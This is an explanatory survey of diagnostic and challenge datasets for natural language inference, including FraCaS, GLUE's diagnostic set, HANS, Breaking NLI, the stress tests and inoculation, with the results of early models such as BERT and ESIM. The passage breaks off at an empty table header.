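FraCaS (Framework for Computational Semantics) was a European research project that ran from December 1993 to January 1996. It produced a suite of inference problems that later became the starting point for GLUE's diagnostic set. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) wanted a fair way to compare language-processing systems that represented meaning in very different ways, so in *Using the Framework* they wrote both the premises and the questions in ordinary English, which favoured no particular system. In their view, understanding a sentence partly consists in drawing inferences from it, so inference problems are the best test of understanding. They also included inferences that do not hold, since otherwise a system could pass by always answering "yes".

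A FraCaS problem has one or more premises, a yes/no question and an answer. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, later rewrote the questions as hypotheses, so that "yes" corresponds to entailment, "no" to contradiction and "don't know" to neutral. He counted 346 problems, four of which lack a question, in nine sections: quantifiers (80 problems), temporal reference (75), ellipsis (55), plurals (33), comparatives (31), anaphora (28), adjectives (23), attitudes such as belief (13) and verbs (8). The answer is "yes" for 52 per cent of the problems, "don't know" for 27 per cent and "no" for 9 per cent. The rest have a qualified answer.

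Three of the quantifier problems, with MacCartney's hypotheses, show how the suite isolates a single phenomenon:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some delegates finished the survey on time. | Some delegates finished the survey. | Yes |
| No delegate finished the report on time. | No delegate finished the report. | Don't know |
| No delegate finished the report. | Some delegate finished the report on time. | No |

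"Some delegates finished on time" entails the more general "some delegates finished", because anyone who finished on time finished. With "no delegate", the inference runs the other way. "No delegate finished" entails "no delegate finished on time", but the reverse fails because somebody may have finished late. Linguists call this property monotonicity. "Some" is upward monotone, because it allows inferences from the specific to the general, and "no" is downward monotone, because it allows the reverse. The 80 quantifier problems test each of sixteen expressions, including "every", "few" and "at most ten", on five patterns of inference, four of which concern monotonicity.

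MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, observed that most systems built for the RTE challenges worked well overall but easily went wrong on inferences involving monotonicity, even though such inferences are very common.

Cooper and colleagues wrote that the suite omits the great majority of inference patterns, and that solving such elementary problems in isolation may not count for much. Finding the relevant premises in a long text is harder. The suite is also too small to train a neural network, and some sections are too small for precise measurement. The verb section has only eight problems, so one mistake lowers its score by 12.5 percentage points.

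Some problems have no single right answer. "Every representative and client was at the meeting" may be about all the representatives and all the clients, or only about people who are both. Cooper and colleagues included the sentence twice, with a different answer for each reading. Forty-one problems have a non-standard answer, and MacCartney used his own judgement to give each a single label where he could.

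### How GLUE's diagnostic set was built

In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues based their list of phenomena roughly on FraCaS but wanted more natural sentences. They searched news articles, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers for sentences that they could easily adapt to illustrate a phenomenon. They then made small edits to produce pairs of sentences with most of their words in common, and labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise. The resulting set has about 1,100 examples, of which 42 per cent are entailment, 35 per cent neutral and 23 per cent contradiction.

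Some sentences are invented rather than taken from real text. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), who surveyed diagnostic datasets in several languages, reprint some examples whose source is given as "Artificial". One starts from "Everyone has a set of principles to live by". Changing "everyone" to "someone" gives a hypothesis that the original entails, and changing it to "no one" gives a contradiction.

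The following pair shows why the direction matters:

- Sentence 1: "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying."
- Sentence 2: "I have never seen a hummingbird."

The label is neutral when sentence 1 is the premise, because the speaker may have seen many hummingbirds, all in flight, or none. The label is entailment when sentence 2 is the premise, because somebody who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still.

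The two sentences differ only by the words "not flying". Deleting words often leaves a true statement, as when "I saw a red car" becomes "I saw a car". A model that always treats deletion as a sign of entailment will get the first direction wrong, because "never" is downward monotone. "Never" is also one of the words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, so a model that relies on that artefact will get both directions wrong.

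The gold label also depends on a strictly literal reading. In conversation, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" suggests that the speaker has seen hummingbirds, and a reader who included that suggestion in the meaning could reasonably choose contradiction for the first direction.

Wang and colleagues checked for artefacts by training two hypothesis-only classifiers, one on SNLI and one on MNLI, and testing them on the diagnostic set. The classifiers scored 32.7 and 36.4 per cent, close to the 33.3 expected from random guessing, so the cues in SNLI and MNLI hypotheses are of little use on the diagnostic set. The set may still have cues of its own, since neither classifier was trained on it, but these would matter less than SNLI's because the set has no training portion from which a model could learn them.

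### The categories

The set has four broad categories, divided into 33 fine-grained ones. An example can belong to several categories, so the counts in the table add up to more than 1,100.

| Broad category | Examples | Entailment / neutral / contradiction (%) | Fine-grained categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 368 | 41.8 / 31.0 / 27.2 | Lexical entailment, morphological negation, factivity, symmetry/collectivity, redundancy, named entities, quantifiers |
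| Predicate-argument structure | 424 | 49.3 / 37.0 / 13.7 | Active/passive, datives, genitives/partitives, nominalization, core arguments, prepositional phrases, relative clauses, coordination scope, anaphora/coreference, ellipsis/implicits, restrictivity, intersectivity |
| Logic | 364 | 35.4 / 37.6 / 26.9 | Conjunction, disjunction, conditionals, negation, double negation, universal quantification, existential quantification, upward monotone, downward monotone, non-monotone, numbers/intervals, temporal |
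| Knowledge | 284 | 41.9 / 26.4 / 31.7 | Common sense, world knowledge |

Lexical semantics covers inferences that depend on the meaning of particular words. One example is morphological negation, as in "agree" and "disagree". Another is factivity, which concerns whether a sentence commits the speaker to a claim inside it. Both "I recognize that X" and "I did not recognize that X" entail X, but "I believe that X" does not.

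Predicate-argument structure is about how the parts of a sentence fit together. "Jake broke the vase" entails "The vase broke" but not "Jake broke", although both hypotheses delete words from the premise. Restrictivity is about whether a modifier narrows what a phrase refers to. Finishing "all of my homework due today" does not entail finishing all of my homework, because "due today" picks out part of it. Getting rid of "all those pesky bedbugs" does entail getting rid of all those bedbugs, because "pesky" only adds a comment.

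The logic category covers words such as "not", "or", "if" and "all", along with numbers and time. The knowledge category contains inferences that need facts from outside the text. For example, recognising that "There are amazing hikes around Mt. Fuji" entails that there are amazing hikes in Japan requires knowing that Mount Fuji is in Japan.

### The R₃ coefficient

Because entailment is the most common label, a model that always answers "entailment" scores 42 per cent without reading anything. Accuracy therefore makes such a model look better than random guessing. Wang and colleagues instead report R₃, a three-label version of the Matthews correlation coefficient that Jan Gorodkin published in 2004. It can be written as

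R₃ = ( *a* − Σ *g<sub>k</sub>* *p<sub>k</sub>* ) / √( (1 − Σ *g<sub>k</sub>*²) (1 − Σ *p<sub>k</sub>*²) )

where *a* is the accuracy, *g<sub>k</sub>* is the share of examples whose gold label is *k*, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share for which the model predicts *k*, and each sum runs over the three labels. The sum in the numerator is the accuracy the model would get on average if its predictions were shuffled at random among the examples. The numerator is therefore the model's accuracy above that level, and the denominator scales the result so that a perfect model scores 1.

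Suppose a model classifies 100 examples that have the same label proportions as the diagnostic set. It predicts entailment 60 times, neutral 25 times and contradiction 15 times, and 55 of its answers are right.

1. Shuffled predictions would be right for 0.42 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.374 of the examples.
2. The numerator is 0.55 − 0.374 = 0.176.
3. For the gold labels, 1 − (0.42² + 0.35² + 0.23²) = 0.648. For the predictions, 1 − (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.555.
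4. The denominator is √(0.648 × 0.555) = 0.600, so R₃ = 0.176 / 0.600, or about 0.29.

For the model that always answers "entailment", the accuracy and the shuffled accuracy are both 0.42, so the numerator is 0. The denominator is also 0 because all the predictions are the same, so R₃ is set to 0 by convention. A negative score means a model gets fewer examples right than it would if its predictions were shuffled, which usually indicates a systematic mistake.

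### Results for the first models

Wang and colleagues tested 17 baseline models on the diagnostic set, using each model's classifier trained on MNLI. The simplest model trained directly on GLUE's tasks was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence in both directions. The best-scoring model added ELMo and attention. ELMo supplies word representations from a language model trained on unlabelled text, and attention compares the words of one sentence with those of the other. The table gives R₃ multiplied by 100, as in the paper.

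| Category | BiLSTM | BiLSTM with attention and ELMo | Range over 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 21 | 28 | 9 to 28 |
| Lexical semantics | 25 | 30 | 2 to 30 |
| Predicate-argument structure | 24 | 35 | 11 to 35 |
| Logic | 16 | 23 | 5 to 23 |
| Knowledge | 16 | 14 | 9 to 27 |
| Universal quantification | 70 | 85 | 3 to 85 |
| Morphological negation | 53 | 20 | 0 to 60 |
| Double negation | 4 | 42 | −20 to 42 |
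| Anaphora/coreference | 21 | 33 | 15 to 40 |
| Restrictivity | −15 | −26 | −36 to 9 |
| Downward monotone | 12 | −3 | −11 to 12 |

Six NLP researchers who labelled 100 of the examples averaged an R₃ of 80. They agreed well with one another (Fleiss's kappa was 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If a model or person uses the three labels in the same proportions as the gold labels, an R₃ of 28 corresponds to an accuracy of about 53 per cent, and 80 to about 87 per cent.

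Most models did well on universal quantification, but Wang and colleagues looked at the examples and found that a cue such as the word "all" was often enough to get the answer right. A score of 85 therefore does not show that a model has learned how universal quantifiers work.

The failures on downward monotonicity are more informative. Wang and colleagues found that the models with attention responded to the relevant changes, such as a deleted word or a more general noun, but inferred in the wrong direction, as if every context were upward monotone. Wang and colleagues connected this to other researchers' evidence that models predict entailment when the hypothesis consists of consecutive words from the premise, a shortcut that the challenge set HANS later tested directly. They had to read individual predictions to find a likely reason, because the category score showed only where the models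 failed.

The diagnostic ranking also differed from the GLUE ranking. The model with the best GLUE average, 70.0, was trained on all the tasks together and scored 22 on the diagnostic set. The same design trained separately for each task had a GLUE average of 66.5 but scored 28 on the diagnostic set. It was also 2.8 points more accurate on the matched set of MNLI, the task whose classifier was used on the diagnostic set. GLUE's average includes many tasks that have little to do with inference.

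### Later scores and SuperGLUE's diagnostics

The SuperGLUE paper by Wang and colleagues reports that by early July 2019, the best system had passed the human average on GLUE's main tasks, but the best R₃ on the diagnostic set was 42, compared with 80 for humans. Systems had improved considerably on double negation but still struggled with restrictivity. The paper describes the disjunction and downward monotonicity examples as adversarial for the leading systems, some of which scored near or below chance. The 38-point gap is good evidence that a model could pass the human average on GLUE without mastering many inferences that linguists consider basic.

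SuperGLUE kept the same diagnostic examples but reduced the three labels to two. MNLI is not one of SuperGLUE's tasks, so the predictions come from a model trained on RTE, which has only two labels. Neutral and contradiction examples are therefore both labelled "not entailment", and the score is the two-label Matthews correlation, which is not directly comparable with the earlier three-label scores. BERT scored 23, and a version trained on MNLI before RTE scored 38. Crowdworkers scored 77, with an accuracy of 88 per cent. The 15-point difference between the two versions of BERT came from extra training data, so a low diagnostic score may partly reflect the small size of RTE's training set.

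SuperGLUE added a second diagnostic, Winogender, which tests for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. Its examples come in pairs that differ only in whether the premise has a male or a female pronoun, and each hypothesis states who the pronoun might refer to. The gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the same answer to both examples. A model that always gives the same answer gets perfect parity but only 50 per cent accuracy, so a high parity score is meaningless without high accuracy. BERT scored 97.8 for parity, but its accuracy was only 51.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues caution that even with high accuracy, a good parity score does not show that a model is free of bias, because the test covers only one form of it.

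All these results date from 2018 and 2019 and do not show what current models can do. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, reports that SuperGLUE's leaderboard has had no meaningful new submissions since late 2022 because the developers of newer models use other benchmarks.

### Comparing models, not categories

In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues advise readers to compare different models on the same category, not one model's scores across categories, because a category's difficulty depends on the examples its makers happened to choose. If they had picked universal quantifier examples in which the word "all" was no help, the scores of 70 and 85 might have been much lower. R₃ corrects for differences in label shares but not for the choice of examples. The human score does not help either, because it comes from only 100 examples, a handful for each fine-grained category.

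Wang and colleagues also describe the set as a tool for analysing errors, not a benchmark. They selected the examples to illustrate particular phenomena, so they do not expect the scores to reflect performance in applications. A total score of 28 depends on how many examples of each kind they wrote. If they had written twice as many restrictivity examples, every model that fails on restrictivity would have scored lower overall.

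Comparisons between models on a single category are sounder, but the small number of examples limits them too. The counts for the four broad categories add up to 1,440, or about 44 for each of the 33 fine-grained categories. A model that gets half of 44 examples right has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 44), or 7.5 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty is probably larger still, because most examples come in mirrored pairs made from the same two sentences, and 44 examples may represent only 22 independent cases.

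In the published results, eight of the 17 models have the same restrictivity score, −15, and the scores for downward monotonicity take only six values. This could be because these categories have very few examples, because the models give the same answers, or both. Either way, small differences in these columns mean little. The total score, based on about 1,100 examples, is much more precise.

### Who decides what counts as a phenomenon

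A small group of experts chose the categories. Wang and colleagues say that their categories are not based on any single linguistic theory and are open to debate. A model could do well on all 33 categories and still fail on a type of inference that nobody thought to include. In adversarial collections such as ANLI, by contrast, people first find examples that fool a model, and researchers tag them afterwards.

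The tags also do not always isolate the cause of an error, because one pair can have several. For example, both lexical entailment and downward monotonicity are tagged in a pair that contrasts a meeting whose timing "has not been set" with one whose timing "has not been considered". A model may get it wrong because it has not learned that setting a time involves considering it, or because it has not learned that "not" reverses the direction of the inference. Tags can also be missing. The hummingbird pair depends on downward monotonicity, but its only tags in the paper are quantifiers and double negation. Wang and colleagues explain that they did not always tag monotonicity because so many examples involve it. The score for downward monotonicity therefore covers only some of the examples that require it.

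AL Jallad and colleagues found that diagnostic suites have no agreed category names and no standard list of phenomena. FraCaS has a separate section for quantifiers, but GLUE splits them between lexical semantics and logic. ALUE, an Arabic benchmark with 1,147 diagnostic pairs, makes quantification a fifth broad category, while the Chinese benchmark CLUE has nine categories with no subcategories. AL Jallad and colleagues propose that linguists agree on a common hierarchy. Without one, scores for "quantifiers" or "logic" from two suites may be based on quite different sets of inferences.

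## Challenge sets aimed at one suspected shortcut

A challenge set tests a guess about why models fail, whereas a diagnostic suite shows which phenomena a model handles badly and leaves researchers to work out why. To build a challenge set, researchers choose a shortcut they suspect models use and write pairs for which it gives the wrong label, so a model that uses the shortcut must fail. The best-known challenge set for NLI, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), tests whether models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains the words of the hypothesis. This suspicion also came up in GLUE's diagnostic results.

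### The design of HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three such shortcuts, which it calls heuristics, and counts the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each one.

| Shortcut: the premise entails… | Pair where it is right | Pair where it is wrong | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
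| Subsequence: any run of consecutive words in it | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent: any complete phrase or clause in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The three shortcuts are nested, because every complete clause is a run of consecutive words and every such run is a case of overlap. The count for overlap therefore includes the other two. Pairs with full overlap make up about 0.6 per cent of MNLI's training data, and 89 per cent of them are entailments. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they seem, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label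 these correctly with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, and still use the first for all other pairs.

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates. One template for the subsequence shortcut, for example, produces pairs such as the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". Each of the three shortcuts has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000.

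Templates let McCoy and colleagues control the examples in several ways. Nearly all the nouns name people who could plausibly do what the verbs describe, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". For pairs that depend on knowing that a verb such as "believed" can take a clause as its object, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction they needed. They also made sure that no pair written for a broad shortcut fell under a narrower one.

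HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart. For example, if a judge helped an actor, the actor may have helped the judge too, which suggests neutral, but a reader would normally assume the actor didn't, which suggests contradiction. If a model trained on MNLI answers neutral or contradiction, both count as non-entailment. Random guessing scores 50 per cent, and so does always answering "entailment".

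### Results on HANS

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: Decomposable Attention (DA), ESIM, SPINN and BERT. DA matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM reads the words in order, and SPINN combines them according to a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar supplied with the input. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MNLI | Shortcut right: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Shortcut wrong: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
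|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

All four models were almost always right on examples where the shortcuts give the correct answer and almost always wrong on the others. BERT's six scores average about 55 per cent, which is close to random guessing, but its errors were systematic and fell mostly in the second group.

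BERT's few successes came from particular templates. It was right on 39 per cent of the conjunction pairs that are not entailments, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". That figure overstates its ability, because it also answered "non-entailment" for 23 per cent of the conjunction pairs that are entailments, so it distinguished the two only weakly. It correctly answered "non-entailment" about half the time for "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned", but never when the second sentence was "The lawyer danced". On subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it scored 0 per cent.

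People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors followed a different pattern from the models' errors. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 crowdworkers for getting simple control questions wrong, and the rest averaged 76 per cent. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent. Some of the subsequence pairs resemble sentences known to mislead readers, such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", which leads some people to say that Jerry played the violin. But the crowdworkers were about as accurate on entailments (75 per cent) as on non-entailments (77 per cent), so the shortcuts are unlikely to explain their errors.

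The models' scores match what the shortcuts predict, but they do not prove that overlap caused the answers. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, odd-sounding sentence would get the same scores. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested the cause more directly by having a language model rewrite high-overlap MNLI pairs to reduce the overlap without changing the correct label. BERT's probability for "entailment" dropped significantly for all three measures of overlap. The rewriting often also removed other suspicious patterns, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of overlap alone.

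### Swapping a single word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) changes one word in a sentence and keeps its structure, whereas HANS changes how the same words relate. Glockner and colleagues took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced a word with a synonym, a more general term, an opposite or an incompatible alternative. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training data, so none was new to the models. Three crowdworkers checked each pair, and Glockner and colleagues discarded any that a worker found ungrammatical or incorrect.

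The resulting set, known as Breaking NLI, has 8,193 pairs. People found it easier than SNLI, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1 per cent compared with 87.7. The models did much worse on it:

| System | SNLI test (%) | Breaking NLI (%) | Breaking NLI, with MNLI added to training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Residual encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
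| KIM (ESIM plus WordNet) | 88.6 | 83.5 | – |
| WordNet rules alone | – | 85.8 | – |
| Always "contradiction" | 33.0 | 87.4 | – |

WordNet is a hand-built dictionary that records which words are synonyms, opposites or kinds of the same thing. KIM uses these relations and lost only 5 points, so the other models probably failed mainly because they lacked information about how the two words were related. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) tested two other encoders, which scored 65.1 and 65.6 per cent, about the same as ESIM.

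The last row of the table shows that a model that always answers "contradiction" beats every system listed, because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions and only 47 are neutral. A high total on Breaking NLI therefore means little by itself. Glockner and colleagues recommend the set only as a supplement to SNLI's test set, and their breakdown by category is more informative. ESIM scored 99.7 per cent on synonyms, 96.1 on colours, 21.0 on ordinals (such as "fifth" and "16th") and 3.3 on planets. The near-perfect score on synonyms probably reflects overlap again, because a model can get these pairs right without knowing any synonyms if it answers "entailment" whenever two sentences are nearly identical.

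ESIM's accuracy on contradictions depended heavily on how often it had seen the same two words contrasted in SNLI's contradictions:

| Training contradictions with the same word pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy (%) | 40.2 | 70.6 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

So ESIM could learn that two words exclude each other, but largely one pair at a time. Its word representations may make this harder. These models start from word vectors, lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words occur, so words that occur in similar contexts, such as "Mexico" and "Peru", have similar vectors. DA, which does not adjust its vectors during training, scored 46.2 per cent on the contradictory word pairs with the least similar vectors and 20.2 per cent on those with the most similar.

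### The stress tests

For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 MNLI examples that one of the best models of the time had got wrong and sorted them by probable cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29 per cent, negation for 13 and missing world knowledge for 12. Another 26 per cent had no obvious cause. Naik and colleagues then wrote programs to generate large test sets for six of these problems and ran four published models and two simple baselines on them. The models scored between 63.5 and 74.2 per cent on MNLI's matched development set.

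| Stress test | How the pairs are made | Accuracy of the six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | Replace a word with its opposite: "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story" | 6.3–36.4 |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number in a sentence from an algebra problem, or add "more than" or "less than" | 21.2–31.3 |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3 |
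| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4 |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.0–63.7 |
| Spelling errors | Swap two neighbouring letters in a word of the hypothesis, or replace one with the next key on the keyboard | 51.1–68.3 |

The added phrases are always true, so they do not change whether the sentence is true, and the correct label stays the same. Annotators agreed with 91 per cent of the labels in the word overlap test and 85 per cent in the length test, so the odd phrasing did not confuse people much. All the antonymy pairs are labelled contradiction, but at least two of three annotators confirmed that label for only 86 per cent of a sample.

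A stress test does not always measure the shortcut it is named after. The negation test was meant to make models answer "contradiction" because of the word "not". Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average, but wrong answers of "contradiction" did not increase. Instead, models answered "neutral" too often. Naik and colleagues suggest that the added words "false", "is" and "true" made the hypothesis less similar to the premise, and that this mattered more than the negation. The word overlap test also made models answer "neutral" too often. For InferSent, wrong "neutral" answers made up 35 per cent of errors on MNLI and 86 per cent on this test.

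The word overlap stress test therefore reverses the design of HANS. Models wrongly predict "entailment" on HANS pairs that are not entailments despite complete word overlap, and "neutral" on stress test pairs that are entailments but have reduced overlap. Both errors would be expected from a model that treats similar wording as a sign of entailment.

### Teaching models the missing cases

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data lacked examples where the shortcut fails, or because it cannot represent the distinction being tested. McCoy and colleagues attributed the HANS results mainly to the MNLI training data. BERT scored 0 per cent on subject-object swaps, although other research had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. It therefore probably had the grammatical information but had not learned to use it for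 inference.

To test this, they generated 30,000 new pairs from HANS's templates and added them to MNLI, increasing the training data by about 8 per cent. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100 per cent on every part of HANS, and their accuracy on MNLI rose by 0.3 points. DA still scored only 26 per cent on the overlap pairs that are not entailments. It ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor" however many examples it is trained on. The experiment suggests that BERT and ESIM lacked the right training data, while DA is limited by its design.

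However, BERT may have just memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing the models on those six. The table gives BERT's accuracy on some of the templates.

| Template | Trained on MNLI only (%) | Trained with most other HANS templates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap, not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| Relative clause on the subject, not entailed | 1 | 93 |
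| "Probably" and similar adverbs, not entailed | 8 | 84 |
| Relative clause to be untangled, entailed | 98 | 20 |
| Passive, entailed | 100 | 0 |
| Passive, not entailed | 0 | 0 |

BERT learned something more general than the templates, since its accuracy on swaps rose from 0 to 100 per cent even though the added data contained no swaps. But it also picked up new shortcuts. When the only passives in the added data were not entailments, it rejected every entailed passive. When the data contained only entailed passives, it accepted every passive that was not an entailment. BERT apparently learned a label for passives instead of identifying who did what to whom.

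The HANS-like training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments in a separate dataset of sentences that compare two things, such as a cat that is "not more nasty" than a dog. Accuracy rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones, possibly because most HANS sentences are short.

Naik and colleagues had a similar result with their negation test. They added to the training set a copy of every example with "and false is not true" attached, and retrained a simple recurrent network. It then scored 68.9 per cent on the negation test, close to its 70.2 per cent on ordinary MNLI. When they changed the added phrase to "green is not red", its accuracy dropped to 49.0 per cent, so it had learned to ignore only the original phrase.

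### Inoculation

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this kind of retraining into a method for finding out why a challenge set is hard. They take a model trained on the original dataset, train it further on a small number of challenge examples, and test it on new examples from both sets. They compare this to vaccination. Three results are possible, and all three occurred in their experiments with ESIM and DA on five of the stress tests.

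| Accuracy on the challenge set | Accuracy on the original test set | Interpretation by Liu and colleagues | Stress tests with this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Stays low | Stays high | The model has a basic weakness | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their labels or artefacts | Numerical reasoning |

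ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90 per cent of the gap on word overlap and negation. Neither model improved much on spelling errors, and a version of ESIM that processes individual letters did no better. The length mismatch result is weak evidence about ESIM, because its initial gap was only 2.5 points.

A model can recover quickly on a challenge set without learning the skill the set is named after. On the numerical test, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly label more than 80 per cent of this test. For instance, 35 per cent of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95 per cent of those have the same label. ESIM had probably learned such rules, and they hurt its accuracy on MNLI, where they do not hold.

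The same doubt applies to the word overlap and negation tests, even though accuracy on MNLI stayed high. Each test adds one fixed phrase to every hypothesis, and the "green is not red" experiment suggests that a model can learn to skip a particular phrase without becoming harder to distract. Successful inoculation shows that the challenge examples were easy to learn, but it does not show that the original data lacked a skill the model has now gained. Failed inoculation is also inconclusive, because a model that learns nothing from a few hundred examples might still learn from the 30,000 that McCoy and colleagues used. The method is also uninformative for tests dominated by one label, so Liu and colleagues left out the antonymy test, where a model would only have to learn to answer "contradiction".

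*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to NLI with tables as premises, training a large RoBERTa model on 100 to 300 examples. The researchers expected the model to then handle both the original and the altered data. It improved on the altered examples but got worse on the original tests, so even a much stronger model had trouble handling both at once.

### When a generalisation test is fair

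A model's failure on a challenge set does not show that it cannot learn the intended rule if its training data also fit other rules. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal condition for ruling out this ambiguity. It applies to tasks in which a function computes the answer step by step up a tree, each step taking the results of the steps below it. A training set is fair if, at every step, each possible input to that step's function occurs in at least one training example. A simple learner that memorises the output for each input at each step will then get every test example right, including combinations it has never seen.

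Their small example uses "if … then" (false only when the first part is true and the second false), "not", and a dummy operator, here called "same", that leaves its input unchanged. These make eight sentences, and four are enough for a fair training set:

| Training sentence | What "if … then" receives | What the inner operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then same(false) | true, false | "same" receives false |
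| If true, then not(false) | true, true | "not" receives false |
| If false, then not(true) | false, false | "not" receives true |
| If false, then same(true) | false, true | "same" receives true |

Together these cover all four inputs to "if … then" and both inputs to each inner operator. The other four sentences, such as "if true, then not(true)", make a fair test. Without the third training sentence, the training data would have no example of "not" applied to "true", so a wrong answer would not be evidence of a flaw in the learner.

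Geiger and colleagues then built a fair NLI dataset. Its sentences combine negation with "every", "some", "no" and "not every". For example, the premise might be "every tall kid happily kicks every rock", which entails the hypothesis "no tall kid does not kick some large rock", provided that large rocks exist. They replaced the English words with artificial ones and used a theorem prover to assign the labels. The models trained on 500,000 pairs and also received the correct answers to the intermediate steps.

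Four standard neural networks scored between 47 and 54 per cent on the test, where random guessing scores 33. One of them had reached 98 per cent on its training data. Two networks designed for the task, which combine premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase along a single tree, scored 80 and 90 per cent. Geiger and colleagues attribute the low scores to the standard models' architecture, since most of them compress each sentence into one vector before comparing the two.

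This is stronger evidence of a model's limits than a low score on HANS, but it depends on what "fair" means. The memorising learner is given the tree in advance, whereas the standard networks had to learn how the two sentences line up, and the definition does not guarantee that the data are sufficient for that. None of the networks was pretrained on ordinary text, so the result does not carry over directly to BERT. The test also cannot be applied to MNLI, because nobody can list all the functions that English uses and all their possible inputs. McCoy and colleagues met part of the condition for HANS by choosing only verbs that MNLI contains in the right constructions, but whether MNLI contains enough evidence about how word order affects inference is a matter of judgement.

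### Counterfactually edited pairs

Templates and added phrases produce unnatural text. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowdworkers instead edited existing SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis so that a different label became correct. Like Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, the edited pairs reveal models that rely on a cue in the sentence left unchanged.

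Edited pairs have also been tried as training data, since they show a model directly which changes matter. The result was disappointing, as reported in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020).

The edits suggest one possible reason. To turn an entailment into a neutral pair by changing the premise, workers often removed words such as "woman", "man" and "girl" and inserted "person", "child" and "people". This works because a premise about a person does not establish that the person is a woman. But it is also a writing habit like those that produced SNLI's original artefacts, and a model could learn to associate vague premises with the neutral label. Workers also tend to make the same few kinds of change, so a model may learn little else from the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava left edited examples out of their training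 data for similar reasons, citing Joshi and He's finding that the benefit depends on the kind of edit.

### Differences between training runs

The same model trained on the same data can behave differently from one run to the next, which complicates the question of whether the data or the model is to blame. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

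| Test | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
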